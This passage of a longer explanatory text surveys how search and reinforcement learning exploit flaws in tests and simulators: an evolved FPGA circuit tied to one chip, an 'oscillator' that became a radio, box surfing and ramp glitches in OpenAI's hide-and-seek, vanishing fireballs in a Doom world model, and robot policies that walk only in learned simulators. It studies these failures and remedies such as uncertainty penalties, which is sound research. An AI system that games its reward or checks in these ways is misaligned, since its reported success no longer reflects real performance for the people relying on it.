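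Babak Hodjat's system evolved a valid solution that looked like an exploit. The task was a standard problem in which a program must pass on the right one of several input signals, and some of the evolved solutions had fewer rules than it seemed to need. The team expected to find a bug in the scoring, so it tested one solution on every possible input, and every answer was correct. The solution was short because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules. It was valid on that software but would probably fail on software that evaluated the same rules in a different order.

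### Does evolving on real hardware avoid exploits?

A search that runs on physical equipment has no simulator whose false physics it could exploit. Adrian Thompson's 1997 paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, described the first experiment to evolve a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip. A computer can rewire this kind of chip, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), by loading a string of bits into it. Thompson's genome was the 1,800 bits that configured 100 logic cells in a corner of the chip.

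The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't supply one. The tones repeat every 1 ms and 0.1 ms, but a cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions. For each candidate, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and compared the average output voltages. With 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, the run took two to three weeks. The final circuit appeared to work perfectly.

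Thompson's evolved circuit needed only 32 cells. A few of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson fixed their values. They must have influenced their neighbours by some other route, perhaps through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis did not fully explain how the circuit measured time. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips worked.

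A circuit that relies on such details might work only on one chip and in one room, so Thompson tested for this. The circuit worked perfectly within about 5 degrees of 31 °C, the temperature range of the chip during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone had brief errors. Thompson also loaded the same design into a different region of the chip, where its score fell by about 7%. After another 100 generations of evolution in the new region, the circuit worked perfectly again. The design also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

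Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's specific temperatures. That is right if "worked" means "worked perfectly", but Thompson measured a gradual decline in performance more than an outright failure.

A more recent circuit was far more fragile. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a set rate, then loaded the design onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third produced a completely different frequency of about 30 kHz. When the team heated the original chip to about 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped. The output recovered as the chip cooled.

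For comparison, the team loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips, and its frequency varied by only about 6% between them. Differences between chips of the same model that slightly shift a hand-designed oscillator can therefore stop an evolved one altogether. The evolved circuit was not very stable even on its own chip, where its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz. Thompson's original task is also achievable on modern equipment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports an evolved tone discriminator on a chip from the same family that Whitley and colleagues used.

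### The oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady rhythmic signal. An ordinary design would use a capacitor to set the timing, but this one had to work without one. The search could connect ten transistors in any way through a board of electronic switches.

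Layzell, who ran the experiment, first tried rewarding only oscillation, and found that this almost never got started by chance. The final score therefore gave some credit for any output at all, even noise:

$$F = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, and $k$ is a constant. The fraction is the ratio between the lowest and highest frequencies measured, so it is close to 1 when the frequency is steady. At frequencies of 60 Hz or less, only $a$ counted, to avoid rewarding hum from the mains. The strength and frequency measurements came from 20 samples over 2 ms, enough time for about 50 cycles at the target frequency.

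Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, their output was weak and its frequency jumped around. They had apparently amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough over 2 ms to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

These radios would not work as oscillators. Their signal would disappear without the computers, and even with the computers running, a longer measurement would have shown that the frequency was unsteady. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as an exploited environment, but the scoring was also flawed because it rewarded amplified noise and sampled too briefly.

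The retelling by Dharna and colleagues leaves out that 10 of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some of those also had odd dependencies. A few stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when the computer reloaded the design, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. In earlier experiments, circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe them, because they had come to depend on it for a path to ground.

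None of this required false physics, because even a hardware test covers only some conditions, such as one chip, one room and 2 ms of output. The designer cares about average performance over all the conditions in which people will use the circuit, but search raises only the average over the tested conditions, just as it raises only $J_{\text{sim}}$ in a simulator. A circuit can therefore gain by relying on anything that happens to stay the same throughout the hardware test. So the "real system" in the test for a valid answer has to include the conditions of use. Thompson's circuit passes if it stays on its own chip in a mild room, but it would fail as a product for decoding data from a telephone line, which is a use Thompson imagined for such a circuit.

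As a remedy, Thompson proposed varying the conditions during evolution. Each candidate would run on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and be scored on its performance across all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so this would not slow the search. Thompson did not promise success, because no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions.

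Evolution on physical machines can produce robust solutions. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. A well-known hand-made design does this by steering gently from side to side, while many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light. Spinning looked inefficient, but it still worked at high motor speeds, where the hand-made design failed, and it coped better with differences between robots. The spinning robots were also less likely to get stuck in corners.

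## What did the agents do in OpenAI's hide-and-seek?

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, each team of agents played against another team that was also learning, whereas in most of the cases so far the test stayed the same. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how the agents learned to build forts, break into them, and eventually ride around on boxes, which nobody on the project had expected. The agents also learned to run away forever, push ramps through walls, and launch themselves into the air. Only pushing ramps through walls clearly depended on an error in the physics engine, though people often describe all of these behaviors as physics bugs.

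### The game

The agents played in a simulated arena built with MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, and some boxes and ramps, among randomly placed walls and rooms. An agent could turn, and it moved by applying a horizontal force to its own body. It could also grab and drag an object in front of it, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it.

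Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that each game lasted 240 moves. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to get away or rearrange the arena, and nobody scored during this phase. On each later move, every hider got +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. A hider's total over the 144 scored moves could range from −144 to +144.

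The reward had no terms for boxes or ramps. It also describes hide-and-seek well, so the exploits in this experiment come more from the simulated world than from the reward.

The agents learned by self-play, so each team's opponents came from the same training process and improved along with it. The learning method was standard, and OpenAI had also used it to train its agents for the video game Dota 2, but the amount of play stood out. Baker told Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, that about 4,000 games ran in parallel and that the whole process took five days. Nearly 500 million games would fit into that time if each lasted about three and a half seconds.

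### Six stages

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against the fort, climb it and drop inside.

The hiders countered that within 10 million more games by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and locking them there. Sometimes they took a ramp into the fort instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*.

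None of this surprised the researchers, who thought ramp defence would be the last stage. No new stage appeared for the next 270 million games, nearly three days at the experiment's average pace. Then, at about 380 million games, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, and travel on top of it to the hiders' fort. They needed a ramp because the boxes were too tall to climb, but locking a ramp didn't stop them from climbing it. The team called this box surfing, and Baker told Benson that it probably surprised them most.

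In the sixth stage, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter, so the seekers could no longer surf on them. Quanta Magazine reports that this happened after 458 million games.

These counts are approximate. Quanta reports that surfing began after almost 390 million games, and in a run that OpenAI timed, ramp defence took 132.3 million games, although the stage counts above add up to only 110 million. The order of magnitude and the pattern in the gaps matter more than the exact figures. The hiders already knew how to drag and lock things when they needed to deal with ramps, so they only had to apply those skills to a new object. The seekers' inventions were harder. Surfing, for example, takes at least four steps in the right order, and a seeker gains nothing from the first three unless it happens to do the fourth.

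### How an agent can move the box it stands on

A person walks by pushing backwards on the floor, and the floor pushes the person forwards. Someone who stands on a crate and pulls at its edges can't travel this way, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. (Sharp jerks can shuffle a crate along a little, since the floor's friction cancels a gentle push completely but a hard one only partly.)

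OpenAI's agents did not walk. The designers gave each agent a force that acted directly on its body, with no matching push on whatever was underneath, and the force worked whether or not the agent was on the ground. If the agent held on to the box beneath it, the two moved as one object:

$$(m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}})\,a = F - f$$

Here $F$ is the force the agent applies to itself, $f$ is the friction between the box and the floor, and $a$ is the acceleration the agent and box share. For the person on the crate, $F$ would be zero, because every push between the person and the crate is cancelled by an equal and opposite one. The agent's force had no opposite push to cancel it. An agent strong enough to drag a box across the floor would have had roughly enough force to surf on one.

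The rule is a good substitute for walking as long as the agent is on the floor, because the floor is too heavy to move and leaving out the backward push makes no noticeable difference. The designers presumably had that situation in mind.

In box surfing, MuJoCo correctly calculated the consequences of a rule that the designers had written. Dharna and colleagues' description of surfing as the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator is therefore misleading, even though they go on to quote OpenAI's explanation of the force. With a much shorter time step, the false energy that pushed Sims's swimmers along would shrink almost to nothing, but box surfing would work just as well.

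Baker and colleagues make much the same distinction. They write that the agents were very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment, and give surfing and running away as examples. They mention inaccuracies in the physics simulation separately.

Switching the force off whenever an agent leaves the floor would stop surfing, but it would also stop agents from driving themselves up ramps. It would be better to apply an equal and opposite push to whatever the agent is standing on. A locked ramp would stay put, so agents could still climb it, but an agent on a loose box would get nowhere. OpenAI kept surfing in the experiment and reported it as one of the six stages. Baker told Quanta that it was "exciting when it did" happen, which makes sense for a project about whether competition leads agents to use tools. Someone training a warehouse robot in the same world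 would have had to fix the rule.

### Running away and getting rid of ramps

Early on, the hiders found a simpler way to win. The arena had no boundary, so a hider could pick up a box and keep running, using the box to block the seekers' view. The preparation phase gave it a head start of 96 moves. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders learned to do this and would therefore always win. But OpenAI wrote in its original caption, which Packt Hub reproduces, that hiders learned this only "in rare cases". This means the agents did not reliably learn to use an obvious exploit that was available in every game.

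Running across an endless plain breaks no physical law, so no physics engine could have prevented this. The researchers stopped it with walls and a 10-point penalty for leaving the play area. Such a penalty works only if it applies repeatedly. A hider scores two points more per move when hidden than when seen, so a hider that would otherwise certainly be found would make up a single 10-point penalty within five moves. If the penalty applies at every move outside, running away leaves the hider worse off from the first move.

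The trick with the ramps did use a fault in the engine. Hiders found that if they pushed a ramp against the outer wall at certain angles, or into a corner of it, the ramp went through and out of the game. OpenAI's caption attributes this to MuJoCo's contact physics, that is, its collision response. (Quanta told its readers that the simulator ruled out impossibilities such as agents walking through walls. It evidently held agents better than it held ramps.)

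Removing a ramp from the arena worked better for the hiders than locking it, because the seekers later used locked ramps at the edge of the arena to get onto boxes.

*AutoDIME* (2022), which uses a smaller version of the same game, takes 10 points from agents that leave the arena or bring an object outside it. The penalty for moving objects outside removes the reward for pushing ramps through walls, but it doesn't fix the fault in the engine's contact physics that makes this possible.

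The seekers also had a ramp trick. Tech Monitor (2019) reports OpenAI's description from the day of the announcement, which said that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Tech Monitor adds that this gave them a view of the hiders from above. OpenAI attributed the hiders' trick to contact physics but gave no cause for this one. One plausible explanation is legitimate physics, since a ramp turns forward motion into upward motion and an agent that keeps driving itself up the slope gains more speed on the way. Another is that a ramp jammed between a wall and a fast-moving agent might overlap with one of them, and the engine would then throw them apart. Logging the contact forces during a launch would settle which explanation is right, but a clip of a seeker in the air can't.

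### What the exploits depended on

The rule that made surfing possible was in the environment from the first game, but no seeker used it until most of the training was over. In some versions of the experiment, the seekers never came close to surfing.

OpenAI compared runs with different batch sizes, meaning different amounts of play behind each update to the policy. Runs with batches of 32,000 or more needed similar numbers of games to reach ramp defence, but the larger batches took much less time. Runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached it in the games allotted. This is probably because a seeker's first successful climb is a rare accident, and a small batch may contain too few of these accidents for the update to distinguish them from noise. Seekers in those runs never met hiders that locked the ramps away, so they had much less reason to try anything as elaborate as surfing.

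This is one comparison within one game, and it measures progress to the fourth stage, which is legitimate play. It doesn't directly measure how often agents exploit anything. (Whether stronger search finds more errors in general is a separate matter with its own evidence.)

The amount of randomness in the arena also affected how many stages emerged. When Baker and colleagues trained agents in versions with less randomness, some produced as few as two. If the arena is always the same, hiders can perhaps settle on a single fort that seekers never get into, and neither side develops a new strategy. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent exploits just by varying the simulator. Variation stops a policy from relying on one particular layout, but in this game it also kept the agents learning for long enough to discover surfing. Every version of the arena had the same rule about forces,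 so rearranging the walls would not have made surfing fail.

The team repeated its training with three random seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices. Three seeds are enough to show that the result was not a single lucky run, but far too few to estimate how often training of this length would end in surfing.

Later work confirms the early stages better than the late ones, so the evidence for surfing comes mainly from OpenAI. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) built a new training system that reached the same quality of solution up to five times faster than OpenAI's had. One of them, Yi Wu, had worked on the original. But they describe the game as having four stages, ending with locking the ramps. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages, in a simpler version with two hiders, one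 seeker, one ramp and one box. The box starts inside the hiders' room in that version, so the seeker would have trouble getting it to surf on.

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the developer MirroS, tested hide-and-seek agents based on pretrained foundation models, which have already learned from huge amounts of data. After each round, the agents wrote down what had worked and what had gone wrong, and passed these notes on to the next round. Within a handful of games, they were building shelters and using ramps. This helps explain why the 2019 agents took so long. They started without knowing what a ramp was for, and the first 100 million games were largely spent finding out by accident.

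### Why competition both finds exploits and answers them

An agent has little left to learn once it wins nearly every game against an opponent that never changes. Self-play prevents this because the opponent keeps learning too. When the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, seekers that used to get into forts began losing because their old policy stopped working. Baker described this to Engadget as a "pressure for the other team to adapt".

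Training doesn't favour fair solutions over unfair ones. If seekers score −1 at nearly every move because the hiders sit in a sealed fort, training will reinforce anything that gets a seeker over the wall even occasionally, whether that is climbing a ramp or exploiting a rule about forces. Box surfing probably appeared so late because good hiders had first blocked the ordinary ways in.

OpenAI also trained agents in the same world without an opponent, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely visited, a method called count-based exploration. These agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose. When the reward was based on everything an agent could observe, instead of only the positions of the boxes, they did even less with the objects. Extensive exploration did not lead the agents to build forts, because a fort had no use without an opponent.

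The same pressure led the hiders to counter surfing. They lost points when seekers rode boxes, so they learned to lock the boxes, without any engineer intervening. The rule about forces stayed the same, though, and a seeker could still ride any unlocked box it found.

Opponents cannot counter every strategy. A seeker that starts 96 moves behind has no obvious way to catch a hider that never stops running, and OpenAI had to change the game. Ramp removal is even harder for seekers to counter, because hiders can do it during the preparation phase, while seekers cannot move. A counter to one strategy can also be an exploit itself, since pushing a ramp out of the world is a very good defence against seekers who climb ramps.

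This makes exploits harder to notice. Feldt became suspicious of the aircraft-brake programs because they reached near-perfect scores too soon. Rewards in self-play don't provide this clue, because one team's gains are the other's losses, and OpenAI notes that reward can't reliably show whether the agents are improving or have stalled. Researchers have to measure the behaviour itself. *AutoDIME*, for example, tracks how far the ramp moves. More movement overall suggests that seekers are using it, and more movement during the preparation phase suggests that hiders are hiding it. The measure works because its designers already knew about both strategies, but nobody had thought to measure box surfing before the seekers did it.

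## What happens when the simulator is itself a learned model?

A learned world model is a neural network that engineers train on recordings of a robot or a game to predict what happens next. Its predictions then replace the physics engine. Policies exploit these models too, mostly by getting into situations that the recordings don't cover. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, people had written the rule that made box surfing possible and could have rewritten it, but a learned model has no hand-written rules to change.

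A learned simulator is attractive because nobody has to work out the physics. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) mentions bags of gravel, the pull-tab on a drinks can and the folding of a T-shirt. These are very hard to simulate by hand, but a camera can record them.

### How a policy practises on predictions

A recording is a long list of transitions, each made up of a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, and the state $s'$ that followed. In the simplest version, engineers adjust a network $f$ to minimize its average squared error over the $N$ transitions on the list:

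$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|f(s_i,a_i)-s'_i\right\|^2$$

Training the policy then needs no robot. The program picks a starting state, the policy chooses an action, the network predicts the next state, and that prediction becomes the input for the next step. Researchers call this chain an imagined rollout. A reward function or a second network scores the steps, and reinforcement learning or evolution adjusts the policy to raise the total score, just as it would in a physics engine.

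The sum above covers only recorded transitions, so a bad prediction for any other state does not increase it. If the robot never fell during the recording, a network can reach a very low error and still predict that a robot tilted 60 degrees will keep trotting.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, give an exact expression for how much a model overrates a policy $\pi$:

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\gamma\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,G(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

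The states $s_t$ are the ones the policy visits inside the model. $G$ is the real reward the policy would go on to collect from the predicted next state, minus the real reward it would collect from the true next state.

So the only errors that matter are those on the policy's own imagined path, which depends on the actions the policy chooses. Training can raise $J_{\text{model}}$ by making the policy better or by steering it to states where $G$ is large. Where the data are dense, $G$ is close to zero, so training has to improve the policy. Elsewhere the model overrates some moves and underrates others, and training steers the policy toward the overrated ones, which is a form of the optimizer's curse. If the robot practised in the real world, trying such a move would soon show that it was bad, but a fixed model never provides that correction.

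### The fireballs that never formed

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) encountered this in *World Models*, in a scenario from the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber built an agent with three components. The vision component compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. The memory component predicted the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent was about to die. The controller, which had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, computed each move from the vision component's output and the memory component's internal state. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by an agent that moved at random, and trained the vision and memory components on the recordings. They then used an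 evolutionary algorithm to tune the controller, with the memory component's predictions entirely replacing the game.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that worked in the learned model but not in the actual game. In some rollouts, its movements kept the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way.

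Such tricks were easier to find because the controller received the whole internal state of the network producing the world, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to access to a game engine's memory. The recordings probably contributed too, since an agent that moves at random seldom does anything sustained or deliberate.

Their remedy was to make the predictions noisier. The memory component doesn't predict one next frame. It gives several possibilities with a probability for each, and the program draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw: at low temperature the program nearly always takes the likeliest possibility, and at high temperature it takes unlikely ones more often. With enough noise, a movement that suppresses a fireball once will fail the next time, so evolution can't build on it. (Domain randomization relies on a similar idea.)

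Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller at five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games for each. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

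At a temperature of 0.10, the controller got its best score in the learned model and its worst in the real game, because the model's monsters never fire. At any moment a new fireball is presumably less likely than no new fireball, so a model that almost always picks the likeliest outcome never produces one. Any controller then survives nearly to the end, and evolution can't tell good controllers from bad ones. The evolved controller played the real game about as well as random movement.

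That makes the top row a weaker example of exploitation than it looks. The danger was missing from the whole model, so the controller didn't have to find a flaw. The vanishing fireballs are a better example, because only particular movements made them vanish.

At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less, though it played more consistently. Noise therefore helped a lot, but choosing the right amount required testing in the real game, because the temperature with the highest imagined score was the worst of the five there.

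### A recording without a fall

The Robotic World Model is a network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. It predicts the robot's next state 50 times per simulated second, using the previous 32 states. Each state consists of 45 measurements, such as joint angles and body speed. In November 2026, the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh completed *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, an audit of the model done mostly on a 2017 laptop.

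The developers had released one recording of 10,000 rows, which is 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground. The robot never falls in it. Singh rebuilt the network, trained three versions on this recording, and trained a policy inside each. Singh then ran the policies in MuJoCo, the physics engine that OpenAI used for hide-and-seek.

Inside the networks, at most one of the policies' 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. In the physics engine, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

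The policies had moved outside the recorded data, with imagined states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from it than those of the developers' own walking policy. The networks also rarely predicted falls, because the recording they learned from contained only flawless trotting. When Singh gave them the true history of a robot that was about to fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

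The developers had also released a trained version of the network, and the policies Singh trained inside it did much better. The first fell in only 10% of episodes. Two later ones fell in 37% on average, so even these policies were far from reliable. The developers' own policy fell once in 80 episodes. As in Doom, the better policy had the lower imagined score (2.07 against 3.79 to 5.13), although a penalty in its reward may explain part of the difference.

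The released network was no better at predicting falls, and missed all 8 falls of its own policy that Singh checked. But its policy stayed much closer to the data, at 1.9 times the distance of the developers' policy. Two differences might explain this. The developers report training on 6 million transitions, about 750 times as many as Singh had, though no record shows exactly which data went into the released version. The released network also had five output layers, and the policy lost reward whenever their predictions disagreed.

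Singh tried each of these and couldn't reproduce the success. With five output layers trained on the small recording, one policy stood still and another fell every time. With 6 million new transitions from the physics engine, the policies still didn't walk. But Singh found two design mistakes in that attempt, so it wasn't a fair test of whether more data would be enough.

More accurate prediction didn't produce better walking either. Singh made 18 copies of the released network and briefly trained them further on data from the physics engine. All 18 then predicted the engine more accurately one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. Those accuracy tests cover the states a competent walker visits, but a policy in training reaches other states. Running the developers' trusted policy inside each network to see how well it walked was a more useful check, though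 a team building its first simulator won't have a trusted policy.

The audit involved no hardware. The "real" falls took place in another simulator, MuJoCo, with a version of the robot that Singh built by hand. The developers' policy does walk in that version, so the physics alone is unlikely to have caused 80 falls out of 80.

### Making uncertainty cost reward

Engineers can estimate roughly where a learned model is unreliable by training an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same recorded data but start from different random weights. The networks converge on the same prediction where data are plentiful and tend to differ where there are none. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that this disagreement reflects a shortage of data rather than randomness in the world.

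Yu and colleagues turned uncertainty into a cost. MOPO trains the policy on a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that uncertainty is penalized. The policy may still visit states and actions outside the data, but only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

The method comes with a guarantee. Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy with the highest penalized return in the model, and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for the total uncertainty, discounted over time, that a policy $\pi$ meets there. Then

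$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\left\{J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\right\}$$

If the penalty is at least as large as the error the model can introduce into the return, a policy $\pi$'s penalized return is never higher than its real return. It is also at most $2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ lower, because the model's errors and the penalty can each reduce it by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. Since $\hat\pi$ has the best penalized return, its real return can't be worse than that of any other policy $\pi$ by more than $2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. The model is accurate along the recorded paths, so $\hat\pi$ should do about as well as the policy that produced them.

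This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the future reward from any state has a known limit, which holds whenever the reward at each step has one. The second, which is much more demanding, is that $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error for any state and action, including those with no data. If $u$ is too low anywhere, the policy can again exploit the model's errors by seeking out states and actions where the networks agree but are wrong.

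Yu and colleagues say that their practical estimate, the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output, has no such guarantee. They also chose $\lambda$ by hand. With rewards of at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, the theoretical value of $\lambda$ is 99, so the penalty for an error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities would cancel almost all the reward of a perfect step.

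The penalty still helped. MOPO scored higher than the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 standard datasets of simulated walkers and runners. On the other dataset, MOPO scored 24, the version without a penalty scored 56, and copying the recorded behaviour scored 112. MOPO also went beyond the recorded behaviour successfully. Using recordings of a simulated cheetah running, it trained a cheetah that jumped as it ran and scored 4,017 on a reward for jumping. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809 on that reward, and the version without a penalty averaged 2,971.

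*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, applied a penalty of this kind to train policies for real robots from recorded data alone. Singh tested the released version of this system and measured how good its uncertainty estimate was. Disagreement among the five output layers ranked errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 with the actual error 100 steps ahead, but it underestimated their size. The true outcome fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, when it should have done so 68% of the time. One cause was that the five layers relied on a shared network containing 89% of the parameters used for each prediction, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

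The disagreement was too small by a factor of 6.6 after one step and 31 after 100 steps. A larger $\lambda$ would make up for a constant shortfall, but no single $\lambda$ can correct both of these.

A policy can learn to avoid the penalty in an unintended way. In one of the networks that Singh trained on 6 million transitions, the output layers disagreed so much that the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. Every further step reduced the total reward, so the policy learned to end imagined episodes immediately, and their length fell from 228 steps to 1.

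### Keeping rollouts short

Errors also build up along a rollout because each prediction is the input for the next. MOPO therefore starts its rollouts from recorded states and stops them after a few steps, so the policy has little time to drift away from the data.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) works out how far ahead a policy can safely plan. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. It proves that practically every imperfect model is exploitable once the policies can vary continuously. But two nearly equal policies in the wrong order are enough to meet this definition, and choosing the worse one may barely reduce real performance.

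The more useful result concerns large mistakes. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any single action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model can't reverse the order of two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both worlds as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps ahead that count. If $\delta$ is 0.001, reversals over 10 steps stay below about 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10, or 1%. Over 100 steps, they stay below about 10 out of 100, or 10%. But $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere, so it could be close to 1 for a network trained on a recording without a fall, and then the theorem guarantees little beyond a single step. The proof also covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions.

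Current robot models predict video, which makes the build-up of errors easy to see. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a model that produces convincing footage of a robot grasping an object with movements that fail on the real robot. They call such footage hallucination. If training counts the footage as a success, the policy learns those movements.

Jiang and colleagues started some rollouts shortly before the critical moment, such as the first contact with the object, so that the model had less to predict. They also updated the model once with recordings of the partly trained policy. They compared their system with WMPO, an earlier method that uses a video model without such protection. Both started from a policy trained to copy demonstrations.

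| Success rate | Copying only | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated tasks), average | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 13.8% | 13.8% | 35.8% |
| Real Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Real Piper arm, three tasks | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

Even without protection, training inside an imperfect model helped on average. It didn't help on the long tasks, which fits the explanation because errors have the most time to grow there. But WoVR also uses a better video model, so its whole lead can't be credited to short rollouts and fresh data.

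Newer models still have this problem. In October 2026, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested several video models over 200 frames in *WoVR+*, and the predictions of every model, including their own, got worse with time. They therefore split long jobs into stages, each with its own test of success, and let rollouts start at the beginning of any stage. Packing a phone, for example, has four stages, and on a real robot this method raised success at the whole job from 30% to 75%. If all four stages were equally hard, a policy that succeeds at the whole job 30% of the time would complete each stage 74% of the time. Only about 40% of full-length rollouts would then reach the last stage, and they would start it from frames blurred by a long prediction.

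Noise had the opposite effect here than in Doom. Reinforcement learning needs random jitter in the robot's commands to try new things, but the jitter made the video predictions worse because the recordings contained no motion that jerky. Zhou and colleagues kept the amount of variation but shifted a whole sequence of commands together to keep the motion smooth.

*HaWMPO* (2026) applies penalties to video models as well, reducing the reward for imagined segments with severe hallucinations. Policies can still exploit the model where such defences are missing or too weak. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports several training runs in which policies partly collapsed into moves that scored well in the video model but made no sense on a real robot. Policies can also exploit the networks that judge success from video. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training against one such network taught a robot to open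 the wrong drawer more often.

### Using the exploits to find the gaps

The most direct fix for missing data is to collect it. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, the new recordings improve the model, and the policy trains again in the improved model. Their Doom task was simple enough that they needed only one pass through this loop.

Amigo and colleagues made exploits part of this loop. They wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They trained a video model on 16.5 hours of the robot handling things without a set task, and then trained a policy inside the model. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the box teleport into its grasp. In another rollout, the box slid towards the hand even though the hand stayed well away from it.

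The team then ran these policies on the real robot, where the box did not move. Those recordings gave the model the data it lacked, because they covered the movements that the policy had learned to favor. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of extra data, the model no longer produced the faults that the team had targeted. A policy trained from scratch inside the model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that copied human demonstrations. The result shows that training inside a learned model can work on a real humanoid, but not that it works better than copying.

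The patched model didn't make every policy reliable. A policy trained in it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded once in 10 attempts. The repair also depends on someone being willing to run a policy on the real machine while expecting it to fail. That carries little risk when the failure is a hand closing on air beside a box, but a robot learning to walk from recordings that contain no falls would have to be allowed to fall.

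## Why does stronger search find more errors in a model?

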